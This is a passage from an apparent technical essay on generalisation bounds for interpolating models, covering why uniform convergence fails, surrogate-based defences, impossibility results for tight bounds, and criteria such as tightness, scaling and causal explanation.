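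Suppose we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set and keep the signals and labels. Each sample's own noise then contributes −32 to its score instead of +32. The total score is about −28, so the classifier gets every reversed input wrong. Yet the noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of datasets, but on the rest it must cover every classifier that training could produce from them. If δ is at most one quarter, at least half of all datasets are kept along with their reversed versions. For nearly all of these pairs, the classifier fitted to one dataset has 100 per cent error on the other, even though its test error is almost zero. The bound must cover this gap, so it must be close to 1. Restricting the class to the classifiers that training actually produces does not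 help, because those classifiers are the ones with this gap.

The same effect appeared in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives an equally likely dataset. The network misclassified all of that dataset, even with 60,000 training points, although its error on fresh data fell like n^(−0.5).

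### A defence of uniform convergence

In the construction, a classifier with low test error has high error on some dataset. Bartlett and Long object that guaranteeing low test error only requires ruling out classifiers that have low training error but high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques give two-sided bounds, and show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem. The bound by Koehler and colleagues for normally distributed features avoids the problem by considering only coefficient vectors that fit the training data exactly. A good coefficient vector would not fit a reversed dataset, so the bound for that dataset would not consider it.

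Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, use a surrogate. For a fitted model f and any other model g,

gap of f = [test error of f − test error of g] + [gap of g] + [training error of g − training error of f].

The surrogate g should be close to f but simple enough for uniform convergence to control its gap. For minimum-norm regression, they take g to be the interpolator fitted to the same X with noiseless labels. The last bracket is then the average squared noise, about σ², and the first is the variance part of the excess risk. They prove that uniform convergence controls the gap of g if the covariance matrices are benign and the signal is bounded, although it fails for f in the same setting.

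In a second example, each input is 2d random bits, and its label depends on whether at most d of them are ones. The learned classifier misclassifies a new input only if it is a training input with every bit flipped. With 100 bits and 1,000 samples, its test error is below 10^(−27), yet uniform convergence gives a bound close to 1. Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by redrawing the first k bits of every training input at random, relabelling the inputs and refitting the classifier. With k = 20, their bound on the gap is about 0.014.

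Both examples show that uniform convergence can be part of a proof about interpolating models. In the regression example it accounts for only the signal part, because the bound on the noise part comes from the effective ranks of Bartlett and colleagues. The first version of the theorem needed slightly weaker conditions than theirs, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected version needs the same conditions as theirs. Negrea and colleagues warn that the decomposition becomes a tautology when g is the same as f or when g does not depend on the data. The explanation therefore comes from the choice of g, for which they offer no general rule.

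### Limits on any bound of a given form

Bartlett and Long's theorem covers bounds on the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator that depend only on the fitted coefficients, the sample size n and δ. It applies to one-sided bounds and to bounds derived by any method, provided that they hold for a broad set of light-tailed distributions and that doubling n increases them by at most a constant factor. Bartlett and Long construct nearly normal distributions for which the excess risk falls like 1/√n, while for most sample sizes any such bound stays above a constant with probability at least one half.

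The proof compares two data distributions that produce almost the same fit. The first is a normal distribution with a benign spectrum. The second picks inputs at random, with replacement, from a list of 1,000 drawn from the first, and adds fresh noise to each label. A sample of 1,000 from the second distribution contains about 632 different inputs, and about 368 of them occur only once. At those 368, the interpolator fits a single noisy label exactly, so its expected squared error on a new label is 2σ², which is σ² above the minimum. They make up 37 per cent of future draws, so the excess risk is at least about 0.37σ².

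The 632 different inputs are also an ordinary sample of that size from the normal distribution. After a small change to the noise to allow for repeated labels, the fitted coefficients have the same distribution for the sample with repeats and the ordinary sample. A valid bound must be large for the sample with repeats. If it depends only on the coefficients and changes little between 632 and 1,000 samples, it must also be large for the ordinary sample, where the excess risk is close to zero.

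A bound could avoid this by using the training inputs, where repeats are visible, or by assuming a distribution for the features, as Koehler and colleagues do. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether a bound that may use the whole training set as well as the fitted model can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true test error for every algorithm and every distribution.

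Suppose a class can label 2,000 points in every possible way, and the training set contains half of them. If the true labels of the other half are coin flips, a model that fits the training set will be wrong on about a quarter of all 2,000 points. If the algorithm favours the true labelling, the model will make no errors. The training set and the fitted model can be the same in both cases, so any estimate of the test error based on them is wrong by at least 0.125 in one case. Gastpar and colleagues prove a general version for sample sizes up to half the VC dimension, which covers at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

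Bounds that depend on the algorithm do not fully solve the problem. If an algorithm can learn a rich enough set of functions, such as certain parity functions (which indicate whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd), no estimate of its test error is within 0.25 of the true value for every distribution.

A tight bound may still exist for photographs and a particular training method, but these results imply that it must rely on assumptions about the algorithm and the data. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that future work should focus on specific combinations of the two. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover.

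### Five separate tests

A bound can be true, exclude some error rates, rank models correctly, shrink at the right rate as n grows, and identify a cause of low test error. The VC bound has some of these properties but not others. It is true for any network, but it is usually vacuous for modern ones, and it ranked the CIFAR-10 networks backwards. It falls roughly like n^(−0.5), close to the n^(−0.43) that Nagarajan and Kolter measured for the test error on MNIST, while the newer bounds meant to replace it grew. It attributes low test error to a small class of models, an explanation that the random-label experiment rules out.

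Identifying a cause is the hardest of these tests. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The length of its weight vector gives a bound on its test error, and this bound may track the error well. But doubling all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the length cannot be what makes the predictions good. The data and the training rule determine both the length and the predictions. Similarly, Zhang and Louis prove that for networks whose predictions do not depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can give the same predictions at every step while measures based on the size of the weights differ by orders of magnitude.

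### What the bounds are for

Lotfi and colleagues argue that their compression bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation. They reason that training finds networks with short descriptions when the data have structure, and that a network that has memorised random labels should not compress this way. Zhang and Louis object that this bound, the tightest available, fails their tests in both its parts, the compressed network's training error and its complexity.

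Another problem is that the bound applies to the compressed network, not the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a small classifier with a good bound, but no uniform convergence bound can extend that guarantee to the original classifier.

Nagarajan and Kolter put more weight on scaling. They want a bound to shrink at the same rate as the test error, however large the bound is. This is sensible because a careful proof may improve a constant, but a bound that grows while the error falls must contain the wrong quantity. The VC bound shows that this criterion is not enough on its own. The right rate also doesn't help someone with one dataset if the constant makes the bound vacuous at that sample size.

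Average-case formulas, which predict the error for a given distribution instead of bounding it for all distributions, avoid both problems. Bartlett and Long's theorem supports this approach by showing that a bound on the interpolator's risk must depend on the distribution to be tight. The ridge formulas use the spectrum and the target, and they matched simulations and image data closely. But they take the features as given, so they cannot explain why training found good ones. They also give no guarantee when the data differ from the assumed model.

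Litman and Guo also regard worst-case bounds as vacuous at practical scale, but they do not hold the features fixed. They treat each training example as a one-point test set for the rest of its batch, which gives an unbiased estimate of how fast the test error is falling at that step, without validation data. Both this estimate and their formula for test predictions require following the training run.

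Someone who only wants to know the error of one network can measure it on held-out data and does not need these bounds. But Gastpar and colleagues argue that a validation set gives "little insight as to why" an algorithm generalises. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a test-set bound as "essentially silent" as a theory, because it depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data. One network's error on 10,000 test images does not show how a deeper network would perform, or how much a second batch of training data would help. A researcher can answer those questions by training and testing more networks, so the case for a theory is strongest where such experiments cost too much to run.
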